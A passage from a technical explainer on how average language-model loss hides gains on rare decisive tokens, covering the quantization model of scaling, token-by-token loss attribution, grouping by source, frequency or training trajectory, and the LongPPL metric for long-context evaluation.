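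The theory predicts that loss is proportional to the number of training steps raised to the power of −0.29, but the measured exponent was about −0.45. One reason is that the networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected. In theory, a subtask 100 times rarer takes 100 times as many steps to learn, but the measured relationship implies about 42 times as many.

The experiment confirms that sudden gains can add up to a smooth average. But the experimenters chose the subtasks and their frequencies, so ordinary text may not have the same structure.

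### Where the loss is in ordinary text

Michaud and colleagues studied real language models from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of The Pile, a public text collection. They recorded the loss on each of about 10 million held-out tokens for models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary). They calculated the exponent of 0.083 from the average losses of the six smaller models, leaving out the largest, which did not fit the trend.

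Tokens with losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. But these tokens contributed little to the average loss. Most of it came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats), depending on model size. At those losses, the model assigns the correct token a probability between 3% and 0.1%.

As an invented example, suppose half the tokens in a text have a loss of 0.05 bits, a quarter have 3 bits and a quarter have 8 bits. The average is 2.8 bits. The quarter with the highest loss contributes 72% of that average, while the half that the model predicts almost perfectly contributes less than 1%.

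A decisive token can move from the high-loss group to the near-zero group as a model learns the relevant knowledge. Its loss falls by several bits, but the high-loss group contains a huge number of other tokens. Many of these, like "capital" and "Australia" in the sentence about Canberra, will stay there whatever the model learns, so a high loss doesn't by itself mean that the model lacks knowledge it could have learned.

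The real losses also spread over a continuous range, rather than forming two groups as in the parity experiment, where the network has either mastered a subtask or is still guessing.

### Tokens that depend on one piece or on several

Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on most tokens improved at several Pythia model sizes. On some tokens it dropped only once, as it would if predicting the token depended on a single piece of knowledge that the network learns at that size. They call these tokens monogenic, after genetic traits that depend on one gene. Tokens that benefit from several pieces of knowledge, each of which lowers the loss somewhat, are called polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes.

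The word "thiamine" in the sentence about beriberi could be polygenic. A model might first learn that "a lack of" often precedes a nutrient, then that beriberi is a deficiency disease, and finally which vitamin is missing. If each step lowered the loss on the token by 1.5 nats, the total gain would still be 4.5 nats, but each step would move the average only a third as much as a single 4.5-nat drop. A developer looking for a sudden improvement might then miss it even when tracking the loss on that token alone.

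The apparent jumps may also be noise, as Michaud and colleagues point out, because the comparison used one training run per model size. Averaging over several runs with different seeds might turn a sharp drop between two sizes into a gradual decline. Noise is a particular concern for rare knowledge because Fehlauer and colleagues later found that models trained with different seeds disagree most on infrequent tokens.

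They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Larger models might learn differently, rather than adding pieces to what smaller ones know, and treating improvement as continuous might be simpler.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" gives only tentative evidence for its theory that models learn knowledge and skills in discrete pieces. To look for these pieces, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and calculated how small changes to the model's weights would affect its loss on each one. They grouped tokens with similar patterns because the model probably uses the same internal machinery to predict them. Many of the clusters made sense, including one of numbers that continue a sequence.

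If α is 0.083, cluster size should be proportional to rank to the power of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On the parity data, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The measurement also covered only ranks 100 to 1,000, so the table's figure for the 10,000th piece is an extrapolation. A sample of 10,000 tokens would be unlikely to contain a token that depends on that piece.

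### Later tests and rival explanations

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for tokens that depend on several skills. They follow the model's weights through training and estimate how much of the change in loss on each example comes from movement in each of many directions. This gives each example several loss curves, and clustering these can reveal skills that the total loss hides. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, clustering by total loss separated the digit positions, while clustering by direction also picked out the skill of carrying a digit. They argue that breakthroughs in particular skills occur throughout training, including when the overall loss curve looks flat.

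Other researchers have used the theory to predict average loss. In a 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud calculated how many pieces a network can learn when it is limited by either its size or its supply of distinct training text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, combined the two limits in one formula and compared it with the standard one, which adds separate terms for model size and data. They fitted both to 20 combinations of model size and training text, with up to 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million distinct tokens, most of them repeated during training. The typical error was 0.013 nats for the formula based on pieces and 0.027 for the standard one. A modified version with one more adjustable number reduced the error to 0.008.

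The standard formula implies that more training text lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. In the experiments, large models benefited more, which is expected if size and data both limit how far a model gets down a single list. But a good fit to average losses can't show that the list is made of discrete pieces, since continuous learning could produce the same averages.

Estimates of α also differ. The cluster sizes suggest 0.24, and the modified formula from Xu and colleagues implies about 0.14. With these values, the 10,000th piece would help on 2.3 or 3.5 tokens per million, respectively, rather than 3.7, which makes little difference to dilution.

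*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extends the quantization model to explain how the range of computations a network can express affects its improvement with scale. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory usually treats skills as independent and additive, although some are built from others. It also notes that researchers can identify the skills only after training, and that many of those they find don't correspond to skills a person would recognise.

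Dependencies between skills can change the order in which a model learns them. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. Specialist knowledge might therefore appear later than its frequency suggests, because the model hasn't yet learned the prerequisites, and then appear quickly once it has.

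Other explanations don't involve discrete pieces. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent for training data from measurable properties of text, including how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. If that account is right, the list of pieces is at best a convenient simplification. Dilution would be unaffected, because the weighted sum is exact whether a token's loss drops in one step or gradually.

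### Most rare knowledge is harmless

Rare knowledge is a poor proxy for hazardous knowledge. With α = 0.083, about 29,000 pieces of knowledge each help on between one and ten tokens per million. Together they cover nearly 8% of all tokens, and learning all of them would lower the average loss by 0.35 nats. Most are presumably facts such as the names of local councillors, the populations of villages and spare-part numbers. If 30 of the 29,000 were hazardous, a model could miss all 30 and learn the rest, and its loss curve would be almost the same as if it had learned them all.

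Scoring rare tokens separately would only partly help a developer detect hazardous knowledge. The average loss over those tokens would be more sensitive to rare knowledge than the overall average, but harmless facts would still dominate it.

Large gains on individual tokens are no better a sign of hazard. Xu and colleagues compared two models with 1.4 billion parameters on 10 million tokens. The models differed only in that one had extra training on text with some words masked, and its average loss was 0.03 nats lower. Its loss was at least 1 nat lower on 6.61% of tokens and at least 1 nat higher on 5.41%, so about one token in eight changed substantially while the average barely moved.

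Of the 0.1% of tokens with the largest gains, 62.6% were continuations of words or parts of words, 16.3% were in non-English or transliterated text, and 11.6% were punctuation. In one case, the better model correctly closed a bracket after a Japanese explanation of a name, while the other carried on in Japanese. The study compared training methods rather than models with different amounts of knowledge, so it can't be used to estimate what share of gains comes from facts. But it does show that many large gains have nothing to do with a dangerous subject.

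The correct token in these cases was often a common one, such as "and", "of" or a comma, but it was hard to predict because the text before it was unusual. Decisive tokens can also be common. Predicting the right digit in the boiling point of an obscure solvent takes rare knowledge, even though digits are common. A list of rare words would therefore miss some decisive tokens.

Not all hazardous knowledge is rare. Ordinary technical writing covers much of computer security, and material that helps someone defend a network may also help an attacker. The skills a model needs for a hazardous subject may also be common, which is one reason average loss can still carry some information about the model's ability in that subject.

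### When training text and evaluation text differ

The quantization model uses a single frequency for each piece of knowledge, but two frequencies matter. How often a piece helps in the training text affects whether and when the language model learns it, and how often it helps in the evaluation text determines how much the average loss then falls.

Only the training share varies in the table. The table assumes a training run of 300 billion tokens, as in the Pythia runs, and an invented threshold of 1,000 examples for learning a piece of knowledge. In every case, knowing the piece lowers the loss by 4.5 nats on one in 10 million tokens of the evaluation text.

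| Share of training text | Examples in the whole run | Training tokens before the 1,000th example | Eventual fall in average loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 300 | never reached | 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 3,000 | 100 billion | 0.00000045 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30,000 | 10 billion | 0.00000045 |
| 1 in 1 million | 300,000 | 1 billion | 0.00000045 |

In the last row, the model acquires the knowledge after a third of one percent of the run, compared with a third of the run in the second row. The eventual effect on average loss is the same in both cases and far too small to detect.

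Such differences are likely because developers choose their training text. Many include a larger share of scientific papers, textbooks and code than a random sample of the web would contain. Some also save specialised material for a later phase of training, as O'Brien and colleagues did in the experiment on removing dual-use biology. If the evaluation text is a general sample of web pages, the model may train on a lot of text about a subject that the evaluation hardly covers. Conversely, a collection of virology papers has a high share of relevant tokens, but the average loss on them won't show a gain in specialist knowledge if the training text contained too little virology for the model to learn any.

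Developers can avoid the mismatch by measuring loss on a random held-out part of the training mixture. A piece of knowledge then has the same share of the evaluation data as of the training data, apart from sampling error. For a piece with a share of one in a million, average loss falls by 0.0000045 nats instead of 0.00000045, which is still far too small a drop to notice.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that if one could estimate how often a skill would help predict the training text, one might forecast when a model will acquire it, without waiting for any sign in the loss. The parity experiment suggests that such forecasts would be rough even for separate skills with known frequencies, and real skills also have prerequisites. For a hazardous subject, the developer would have to estimate the share of decisive tokens, not of all tokens in documents on the subject.

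## Splitting a loss difference token by token

A developer who keeps the loss on every token, rather than only the mean, can trace a difference in average loss between two models to the tokens that produced it. This method, called loss attribution, takes almost no extra computation, because evaluation software already computes every per-token loss to get the average.

The two models can be an earlier and a later copy from one training run, or models from separate runs. The procedure is the same:

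1. Choose an evaluation text that neither model saw in training, and decide how to group its tokens.
2. Run both models over the text and record the loss on every token.
3. Align the two lists of losses, so that each entry covers the same piece of text for both models.
4. At each position, subtract the first model's loss from the second model's. A negative difference means that the second model predicted that piece of text better.
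5. Add up the differences within each group.
6. Report each group's size, its mean difference and its share of the total difference.

If group g has n_g of the N tokens and a mean difference of d_g, then

change in average loss = (1/N) × Σ n_g × d_g

A group's share of the loss difference is its term, n_g × d_g, divided by the sum of all the groups' terms. The shares add up to 100% if every token belongs to exactly one group.

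### An average that improves while one group gets worse

In this invented example, a developer compares an earlier and a later copy of a model on a text of a million tokens.

| Group | Tokens | Mean change, in nats | Total change, in nats | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 150,000 | −0.12 | −18,000 | 35.8% |
| Legal documents | 49,900 | +0.16 | +7,984 | −15.9% |
| Decisive medical tokens | 100 | −3.00 | −300 | 0.6% |
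| Everything else | 800,000 | −0.05 | −40,000 | 79.5% |
| All tokens | 1,000,000 | −0.0503 | −50,316 | 100% |

The average loss fell by 0.05 nats, and legal documents have a negative share of that fall because the later model is worse at legal text. The decisive medical tokens improved about 60 times as much as the average token, yet they account for only 0.6% of the fall. If their loss had risen by 3 nats instead, the average would still have fallen by 0.0497 nats.

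During one small language model's training run, a skill got worse while the average loss improved. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, whose average loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 nats at training step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000. Over the same steps, its accuracy on one task dropped below chance and then recovered. The task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John". Accuracy depends only on which name is more probable, so the loss on "Mary" could have fallen even while the model increasingly favoured "John". A token-by-token attribution would show whether it did, because it reports the loss on the correct name directly.

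Shares become misleading when the total change is close to zero. Suppose average loss falls by 0.0000045 nats, as in the one-in-a-million example, and the differences on individual tokens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. The improvements on individual tokens then add up to about 44,000 times the total fall, and the tokens that got worse cancel nearly all of it. In such cases the change in nats is more informative than the share.

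### Models that split text differently

Aligning the losses is trivial if both models use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If they don't, even their average losses per token aren't comparable. Taylor and McCoy found that on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the Mixtral models' tokenizer produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama 3's. Dividing Mixtral 8x7B's total loss by Llama 3's token count raised its perplexity from 4.10 to 4.99. The correction can also reverse a ranking. It raised Qwen 2.5 1.5B's perplexity from 9.80, which was below Llama 3.2 1B's 10.20, to 10.63.

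That formula corrects only the average over a whole text. To compare models position by position, one can split the text wherever both tokenizers have a boundary at the same byte, then add up each model's losses between the splits. These sums are comparable because the losses on consecutive tokens add up to the negative log probability of the whole stretch. Here are invented losses for two models reading "a lack of thiamine".

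| Stretch of text | First model | Second model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a lack of | "a" 1.20, "lack" 1.20, "of" 0.01; total 2.41 | "a lack of" 2.60 | +0.19 |
| thiamine | "thiamine" 0.69 | "th" 3.10, "iam" 0.90, "ine" 0.05; total 4.05 | +3.36 |

The second model's tokenizer treats "a lack of" as a single token, so the model has no separate loss for "lack". Longer tokens make the comparison coarser, especially multi-word tokens like SuperBPE's. The sum is also a slight approximation, because a model could produce "thiamine" from other combinations of its tokens and the sum counts only the standard one. Taylor and McCoy mention a method that counts every combination, but it requires much more computation.

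Another approach assigns the losses to individual bytes. *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, the documentation for a tool from the open language-model project Marin, describes running two models on the same documents, each with its own tokenizer. The tool maps the token losses back onto the bytes and reports the gap between the models in bits per byte for each labelled slice of the text.

Loss differences on single bytes don't mean much. If we spread each token's loss evenly over its bytes, the first model has 0.09 nats on every letter of "thiamine", while the second has 1.55 nats on each letter of "th" and 0.02 on each letter of "ine". The second model looks better at the end of the word only because its earlier tokens have already made the ending easy to predict. Summing the loss over the bytes between shared token boundaries removes this artefact.

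### Grouping by document source or subject

Grouping by source is easiest, because the labels usually come with the text. Held and colleagues used such groups to compare how quickly loss on different kinds of text falls as compute increases. Marin's tool combines the results for datasets that share a tag. By default, it scores at most 256 documents per dataset and at most 32 kibibytes of each document. At four bytes per token, that is about 2 million tokens per dataset, of which a hazard share of one in a million would be two tokens. To measure loss on a hazardous subject, a developer would need datasets on that subject rather than additional general ones.

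Even a dataset of virology papers consists mostly of ordinary tokens. If one token in 200 is decisive and the model's loss on each of those falls by 4.5 nats, the average loss for the dataset falls by only 0.0225 nats. Learning how the papers format their references could lower the average by the same amount. Grouping by source also misses relevant passages in documents from other sources, such as a mention of salmonella in an article on hydroponic farming.

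A classifier that labels individual tokens by subject, as Rathi and Radford's does for medicine, can find such passages. But when the tokens of interest are very rare, most of the tokens flagged by even an accurate classifier can be errors. Suppose a text of 10 million tokens has ten decisive ones, and the classifier finds all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It then flags about 10,010 tokens in total. A gain of 4.5 nats on each decisive token becomes a mean gain of 0.0045 nats across the flagged tokens. This is about 1,000 times the average gain over the whole text, but it is still easy to mistake for a slight general improvement.

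Subject labels can also miss decisive tokens that don't look technical, such as "lack" in the sentence about beriberi. Extending the label to neighbouring tokens would catch some of these, but it would include more tokens that require no knowledge.

### Grouping by token frequency

Counting how often each token occurs requires no judgement about subjects. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, used such counts to define a token-balanced loss. A token type is an entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, such as "the", and every appearance of "the" in a text is an occurrence of that type. The ordinary average gives each occurrence the same weight. The token-balanced loss first averages over the occurrences of each type and then over the types:

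token-balanced loss = (1/V) × Σ (mean loss on the occurrences of type v)

where V is the number of types. A type that occurs once therefore counts as much as "the".

Pinto and colleagues used it to study weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's weights small. They trained models on film reviews with a vocabulary of 32,005 types. Raising weight decay from 0 to 1 increased the average loss from 0.051 to 0.068 nats and the token-balanced loss from 0.066 to 0.163. The average rose by a third, which they describe as largely unchanged, while the token-balanced loss rose to about two and a half times its original value. Both are losses on the training text, which the models had nearly memorised. An average loss of 0.051 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 95% for the correct token. The experiment therefore shows that the average can understate damage to rare tokens, but not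 how large the effect would be on new text.

The token-balanced loss can be better or worse than the ordinary average for finding hazardous knowledge. In a text of N tokens containing V distinct types, each occurrence of a type that appears n times has a weight of 1/(V × n) in the token-balanced loss and 1/N in the ordinary average. The token-balanced weight is therefore higher only if the type appears fewer than N/V times, which is about 31 times for a text with a million tokens and 32,005 types.

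The table assumes a gain of 4.5 nats on a single decisive occurrence and no change elsewhere.

| How often the token type occurs | Fall in average loss, in nats | Fall in token-balanced loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.0000045 | 0.00014 |
| 20 times | 0.0000045 | 0.0000070 |
| 3,000 times | 0.0000045 | 0.000000047 |

Balancing makes the gain 31 times larger if the decisive token is the only occurrence of its type, but about 96 times smaller if it is a digit that occurs 3,000 times. Knowledge of a temperature or a quantity would therefore be harder to detect with balancing.

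Rare words aren't necessarily made of rare tokens. In one of the film reviews, the tokenizer splits "vulnerable" into "v", "ulner" and "able". A technical term can likewise consist of common pieces, so counting tokens doesn't reveal that the word is unusual. Counting whole words would solve this problem, but most rare words have nothing to do with hazardous knowledge.

### Grouping by the path of the loss during training

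Researchers can also sort tokens by how their loss changed over a training run. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) did this with TinyLlama, a model with about 1 billion parameters that had already had extensive general training. They trained it on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and saved a copy after every billion. They measured each copy's loss on about 320,000 validation tokens and fitted a straight line to each token's losses. A token's loss counted as falling or rising if its line fell or rose by more than 0.2 between the first copy and the last. They divided the remaining tokens into high-loss and low-loss by comparing their final loss with the average.

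The loss fell notably on 26% of tokens, stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%.

Some of the rises may be noise. Lin and colleagues found that the loss on many tokens fluctuated throughout training. If the loss on a token had no trend but varied independently from copy to copy with a standard deviation of 0.2, a line fitted to 16 copies would rise by more than 0.2 about 11% of the time. It would fall by that much just as often, so such noise can't explain why the loss fell on more than twice as many tokens as it rose on.

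A straight line is also a poor description of sudden learning. If the loss on a token dropped by 0.5 nats at the last of the 16 copies, the fitted line would fall by only 0.17, and the token wouldn't count as improving. Later work suggests that sudden drops are common. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained models of up to 6 billion parameters in more than 110 runs. They found that the loss on a token typically stays on a plateau, drops within a short part of training and then settles on a lower plateau. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token instead of a line:

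loss at step a = final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ × (a − τ))]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), τ is the step at the middle of the drop and λ determines how abrupt the drop is. The values of τ roughly follow a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. Combining these values with one typical drop shape reproduces the change in average loss over training. This supports the idea above that a smooth curve can be the sum of many separate drops, and extends it from an artificial task to ordinary text.

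Wang and colleagues also compared the same tokens in three training runs with different seeds, and the loss on the examples they show dropped at similar times. The timing for those tokens therefore depends more on the text than on chance. This is consistent with the disagreement between seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues found, because the probabilities can still differ after the drop. The fitted curve captures only the main drop on each token, so it can't show whether several smaller pieces of knowledge contributed.

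The later study confirms that tokens improve at very different times, but it doesn't establish whether the 12% figure holds for other models, because that figure describes a model moving from general text to mathematics, whereas Wang and colleagues followed models from the start of training. They also allowed for rising losses in their fits, to accommodate forgetting. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) links the forgetting of memorised passages to conflicting weight changes from other training text. This is a possible mechanism for the rising losses, but whether it applies to text the model never memorised is an open question.

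Lin and colleagues used their result to develop a different training method. They trained a reference model on 0.5 billion carefully chosen mathematical tokens and compared its loss on each token with that of the model they were training. They updated the model only on the 60% of tokens with the largest gap. The resulting model averaged 38.1% on a set of mathematics tests, compared with 21.6% for ordinary training on the same pages. Its loss on the unselected tokens rose considerably, so an average over all tokens would have hidden at least part of the improvement. They tested the method only on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

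Tracking how a token's loss changes during training is useful for finding out when a model learned to predict it, but less useful for finding which tokens reflect hazardous knowledge. The loss on a chemical name and the loss on a football result can drop at the same step, which can put both tokens in the same group. And if a group consists of tokens selected because their loss fell, it will account for the improvement because of how it was selected.

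### One change can affect many tokens

Subtracting losses token by token gives an exact difference for each token, but it doesn't identify the knowledge behind that difference. A single fact about beriberi helps predict both "lack" and "thiamine", and the gain on a polygenic token comes from several pieces of knowledge.

The problem is more serious when researchers compare two versions of a text instead of two models. They might replace a correct word with a wrong one and measure how much worse the same model predicts the passage. But every later prediction depends on the altered word, so the losses on the following tokens change too.

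*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a loss difference falls on the words that matter. Four open models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, were given pairs of prompts that differed only in a few pivotal tokens. In one pair, the first prompt states that "Katherine can't help herself" is grammatical and "Katherine can't help himself" is not, and the second swaps the two sentences. If the models rely on the expected cue, most of the difference in loss between the prompts should fall on "herself" and "himself".

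The pivotal tokens had more influence than other tokens, but on most tasks they explained no more than about half of the difference. Full stops accounted for some of the rest. In the detailed results for DUST, a test of ambiguous sentences, pivotal tokens sometimes explained the entire difference, although the abstract states that they "never fully explain perplexity shifts".

Part of the shortfall may come from the measure itself. Prins and colleagues define it as the average share of the pivotal tokens, minus the median share of all tokens. If two pivotal tokens together account for the whole difference, their average share is only 50%, even though the other tokens explain none of it. A pair with one pivotal token could still reach 100%. The measure corrects for the number of tokens, but a developer who wants to know how much of a difference a group of tokens explains would need to add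 their shares, not average them.

Their percentages also don't translate directly into shares of loss. They used each token's perplexity, 1/p, because it exaggerates very low probabilities, which they wanted to detect. For the two readers of the beriberi sentence, "thiamine" accounts for 97% of the difference in 1/p but only about three quarters of the difference in loss.

In a control test with made-up words, replacing one of them with a real word also changed the loss on other tokens. Prins and colleagues suggest that the real word disturbs the model's predictions for its neighbours. Researchers who edit a text to test for hazardous knowledge therefore need to report the loss on the edited word separately from the loss on the words after it. Comparing two models on the same unedited text avoids the problem.

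### False finds from searching many tokens

Sorting tokens by how much a model's loss improved on each can bring up mostly tokens that have nothing to do with hazardous knowledge. Suppose a text of 10 million tokens contains ten decisive tokens on which a model gained 4.5 nats each, and that one in 100,000 of the other tokens gained at least as much for unrelated reasons. About 110 tokens then show gains that large, and only ten of them reflect hazardous knowledge. The rate of one in 100,000 is invented, but large gains on individual tokens were common in the comparison by Xu and colleagues.

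Searching through groups has the same problem. If a developer tests 20 unrelated subjects and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Dividing the 5% by the number of subjects keeps the overall risk at or below 5%, but each subject then needs a larger gain or more text to pass the test.

It is safest to define the groups before looking at the losses. If an unexpected pattern turns up, the developer can write it down as a rule, such as "names of vitamins that follow the name of a disease", and test the rule on new text. That text should come from different documents rather than other sentences in the same ones, since neighbouring tokens tend to improve together. The developer can't check a list of individual tokens this way, because those exact tokens won't recur in the same context.

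Testing on fresh text can show that one model predicts a kind of token better than another, but not why. If the models come from separate training runs, the random seed might explain the difference. One model may also have seen the evaluation documents during training. Marin's documentation warns that this can happen with code and web pages, and advises developers to "treat row-level surprises as hypotheses" and check where the text came from.

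*Zoology* (2023) attributes a gap between models to tokens chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on the losses. It compares models that use attention, the standard mechanism for relating each token to earlier ones, with models that use gated convolutions, an alternative that takes less compute. The models had 70 to 360 million parameters and were each trained on 10 billion tokens. To explain why attention did better, the study separated out tokens that a model could predict by recalling something from earlier in the same text. These tokens accounted for 82% of the perplexity gap on average.

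*Just read twice* (2024) gives such a rule, selecting each token that completes a pair seen earlier in the text but rarely in training. The model can't easily have memorised such a pair, so it has to use the earlier text to predict the token. The rule is a heuristic, since a model may predict some of these tokens from grammar alone.

A developer looking for hazardous knowledge could reverse the rule and drop each technical term's repeat mentions within a document. If a health leaflet mentions thiamine ten times, a model without any medical knowledge may predict the later mentions well by copying the first. Counting all ten would make that model look much more knowledgeable than it is.

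## Selecting decisive tokens: the evidence from long documents

Copying from earlier text can also be the ability someone wants to measure. If page 2 of a government report names a contractor and page 60 mentions the firm again, a model predicts the name well only if it can still use page 2. It can predict almost everything else on page 60 from the last few paragraphs. Long-document reading is the best-measured case of this dilution. It concerns memory for distant text, not hazardous knowledge, but public benchmarks exist for it, so researchers can check whether loss on a few selected tokens tracks the ability better than average loss does.

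Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that perplexity, which is calculated from average loss, had almost no relation to how well models did on tests of long-document reading (*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*). Many developers had relied on low perplexity on long text to claim that they had extended a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) to 32,000, 128,000 or even millions of tokens.

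Fang and colleagues first looked at LongEval, a test in which the model gets a long list of labelled lines and has to give the number on one of them. A typical answer repeats the question's wording, including the label "tender-clause", and then gives the number, 45129. Even a model with a short memory can predict the repeated words. They tested two models on lists of about 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. Perplexity on the number correlated strongly with accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the answer had almost no correlation with it.

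### A rule for choosing the tokens

Ordinary text has no labelled answers, so Fang and colleagues had a reference model find the tokens that depend on distant text. The reference model predicts each token twice, once from everything before it and once from only the last K tokens. K was 4,096 in the main experiments. The difference is

gain = ln P(token, given all earlier text) − ln P(token, given the last K tokens)

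A token counts as decisive if its gain is above 2 and ln P(token, given all earlier text) is above −2. The first condition means that the distant text makes the token more than e² (about 7.4) times as probable. The second means that the reference model gives the token a probability of more than e⁻² (about 13.5%) given all earlier text, which excludes tokens that remain hard to predict. A token that already has a probability above 13.5% from nearby text can't qualify, because a 7.4-fold increase would take it above 100%.

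Here are invented probabilities for four tokens in a report that named a contractor, Halvorsen, 20,000 tokens earlier.

| Token | Probability from nearby text | Probability from all earlier text | Gain, in nats | Log of the second probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halvorsen | 0.004 | 0.70 | 5.16 | −0.36 | Yes |
| audit | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.10 | −0.11 | No, the gain is too small |
| 1987 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 5.30 | −3.91 | No, it is still hard to predict |
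| of | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 | −0.01 | No, the gain is too small |

For "Halvorsen", ln 0.70 is −0.36 and ln 0.004 is −5.52, so the gain is 5.16 nats and the token passes both conditions. The model under test then has to predict the same token from all the earlier text. If it gives "Halvorsen" a probability of 0.25, its loss on that token is 1.39 nats.

LongPPL, the measure that Fang and colleagues propose, is ordinary perplexity restricted to the M tokens that the rule keeps:

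LongPPL = exp(−(1/M) × Σ ln Q(token, given all earlier text))

where Q is the probability from the model under test. If "Halvorsen" were the only token kept, LongPPL would be 1/0.25, or 4.

The experimenters could test the rule on LongEval because they knew which tokens were answers. With Mixtral-8x7B as the reference model, most answer tokens had a gain above 2 and most of the others had a gain below 0.5. Gain alone classified 85.6% of tokens correctly. Adding the second condition raised accuracy to 98.2%, so most of the errors had come from tokens that were hard to predict with any amount of context.

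### How well LongPPL tracks the benchmarks

Fang and colleagues calculated LongPPL for a range of long-context models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the reference model. They then correlated the results with the models' scores on three benchmarks. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rise in a straight line as perplexity falls, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

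| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| LongPPL with graded weights | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

On LongEval and RULER, models with lower ordinary perplexity tended to do slightly worse.

The version with graded weights keeps every token and weights it by how many times more probable the distant text makes it, up to a cap. Tokens that don't benefit from the distant text get a weight of about 1, but there are so many of them that they still make up most of the total weight. If 1.4% of tokens had a weight of 5 and the rest had a weight of 1, the 1.4% would make up less than 7% of the total. Weighting helps with dilution only if the weights are extreme or the rule drops most tokens.

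The result doesn't depend on one reference model. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations were −0.96, −0.89 and −0.90. The thresholds matter somewhat more. Lowering the required gain from 2 to 1 weakened the correlation with RULER to −0.75, though raising the other threshold to −1 as well brought it back to −0.92. When each model selected its own tokens, LongPPL no longer separated good long-context models from poor ones, likely because a model that uses long context poorly selects only the few tokens on which it uses that context well.

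Fang and colleagues also trained models with more weight on tokens that benefit from distant text. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on books this way, Llama-2-7B answered 46% of LongEval questions correctly, compared with 24% after ordinary training on the same books. A correlation between models could have some other cause, so this result adds support for the view that the ability depends on predicting these tokens well. But the gain on LongBench, which covers a wider range of tasks, was only 0.6 points.

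### How rare the selected tokens are

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most detailed count. It applied the rule to 10,000 government reports, each cut to at most 32,768 tokens, with Llama-3.1-8B as the reference model. The rule kept 4.66 million of 327.5 million tokens, or 1.42%. Reports had between 6 and 7,127 such tokens, with a median of 330. On another 25.2% of tokens, the reference model predicted well from the whole text but did slightly better from nearby text alone.

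The selected tokens' share, 1.42%, is about 14,000 times the share in the one-in-a-million example. If a model improved by 1 nat on every selected token, its average loss would fall by 0.014 nats, about five times the standard deviation between training runs that Ajroldi and colleagues measured. So dilution here is mild, and random variation alone doesn't explain why ordinary perplexity didn't track the benchmarks.

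A better explanation is that the models also differed in how well they predicted everything else. Suppose model A is 0.05 nats better than model B on the other 98.58% of tokens. To match A's average loss, B would have to be 3.5 nats better on the selected tokens, a 32-fold difference in probability. If only one token in a million were hazard-relevant, B would have to be 50,000 nats better on each of those tokens, which is impossible in practice. Average loss is therefore an even poorer guide to rare knowledge when comparing two different models than when following one model through training.

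The share also depends on the text. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, used government reports truncated at about 16,000 tokens. The reports averaged 78 selected tokens out of about 13,300, or 0.6%. Shorter documents presumably have fewer selected tokens because fewer positions have much distant text before them.

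### Estimates from a handful of tokens

Averaging over fewer tokens removes irrelevant ones but makes the estimate less stable. In preliminary experiments for their paper on hybrid architectures, Qiao and colleagues found that LongPPL was often unstable, and occasionally extremely large, for documents with fewer than ten selected tokens. They dropped these documents, leaving 8,898 of 10,000.

This is ordinary sampling error, magnified because perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss. If the losses on selected tokens have a standard deviation of 2.4 nats, as in the sentence about Canberra, the mean over five tokens has a standard error of 1.07 nats. An error of that size multiplies or divides the perplexity by 2.9. With 78 tokens the factor is 1.3, and with 330 it is 1.14. For the October count, Qiao and colleagues avoided the problem by pooling the losses on all 4.66 million selected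 tokens before taking the exponential, so a report with six selected tokens had little influence.

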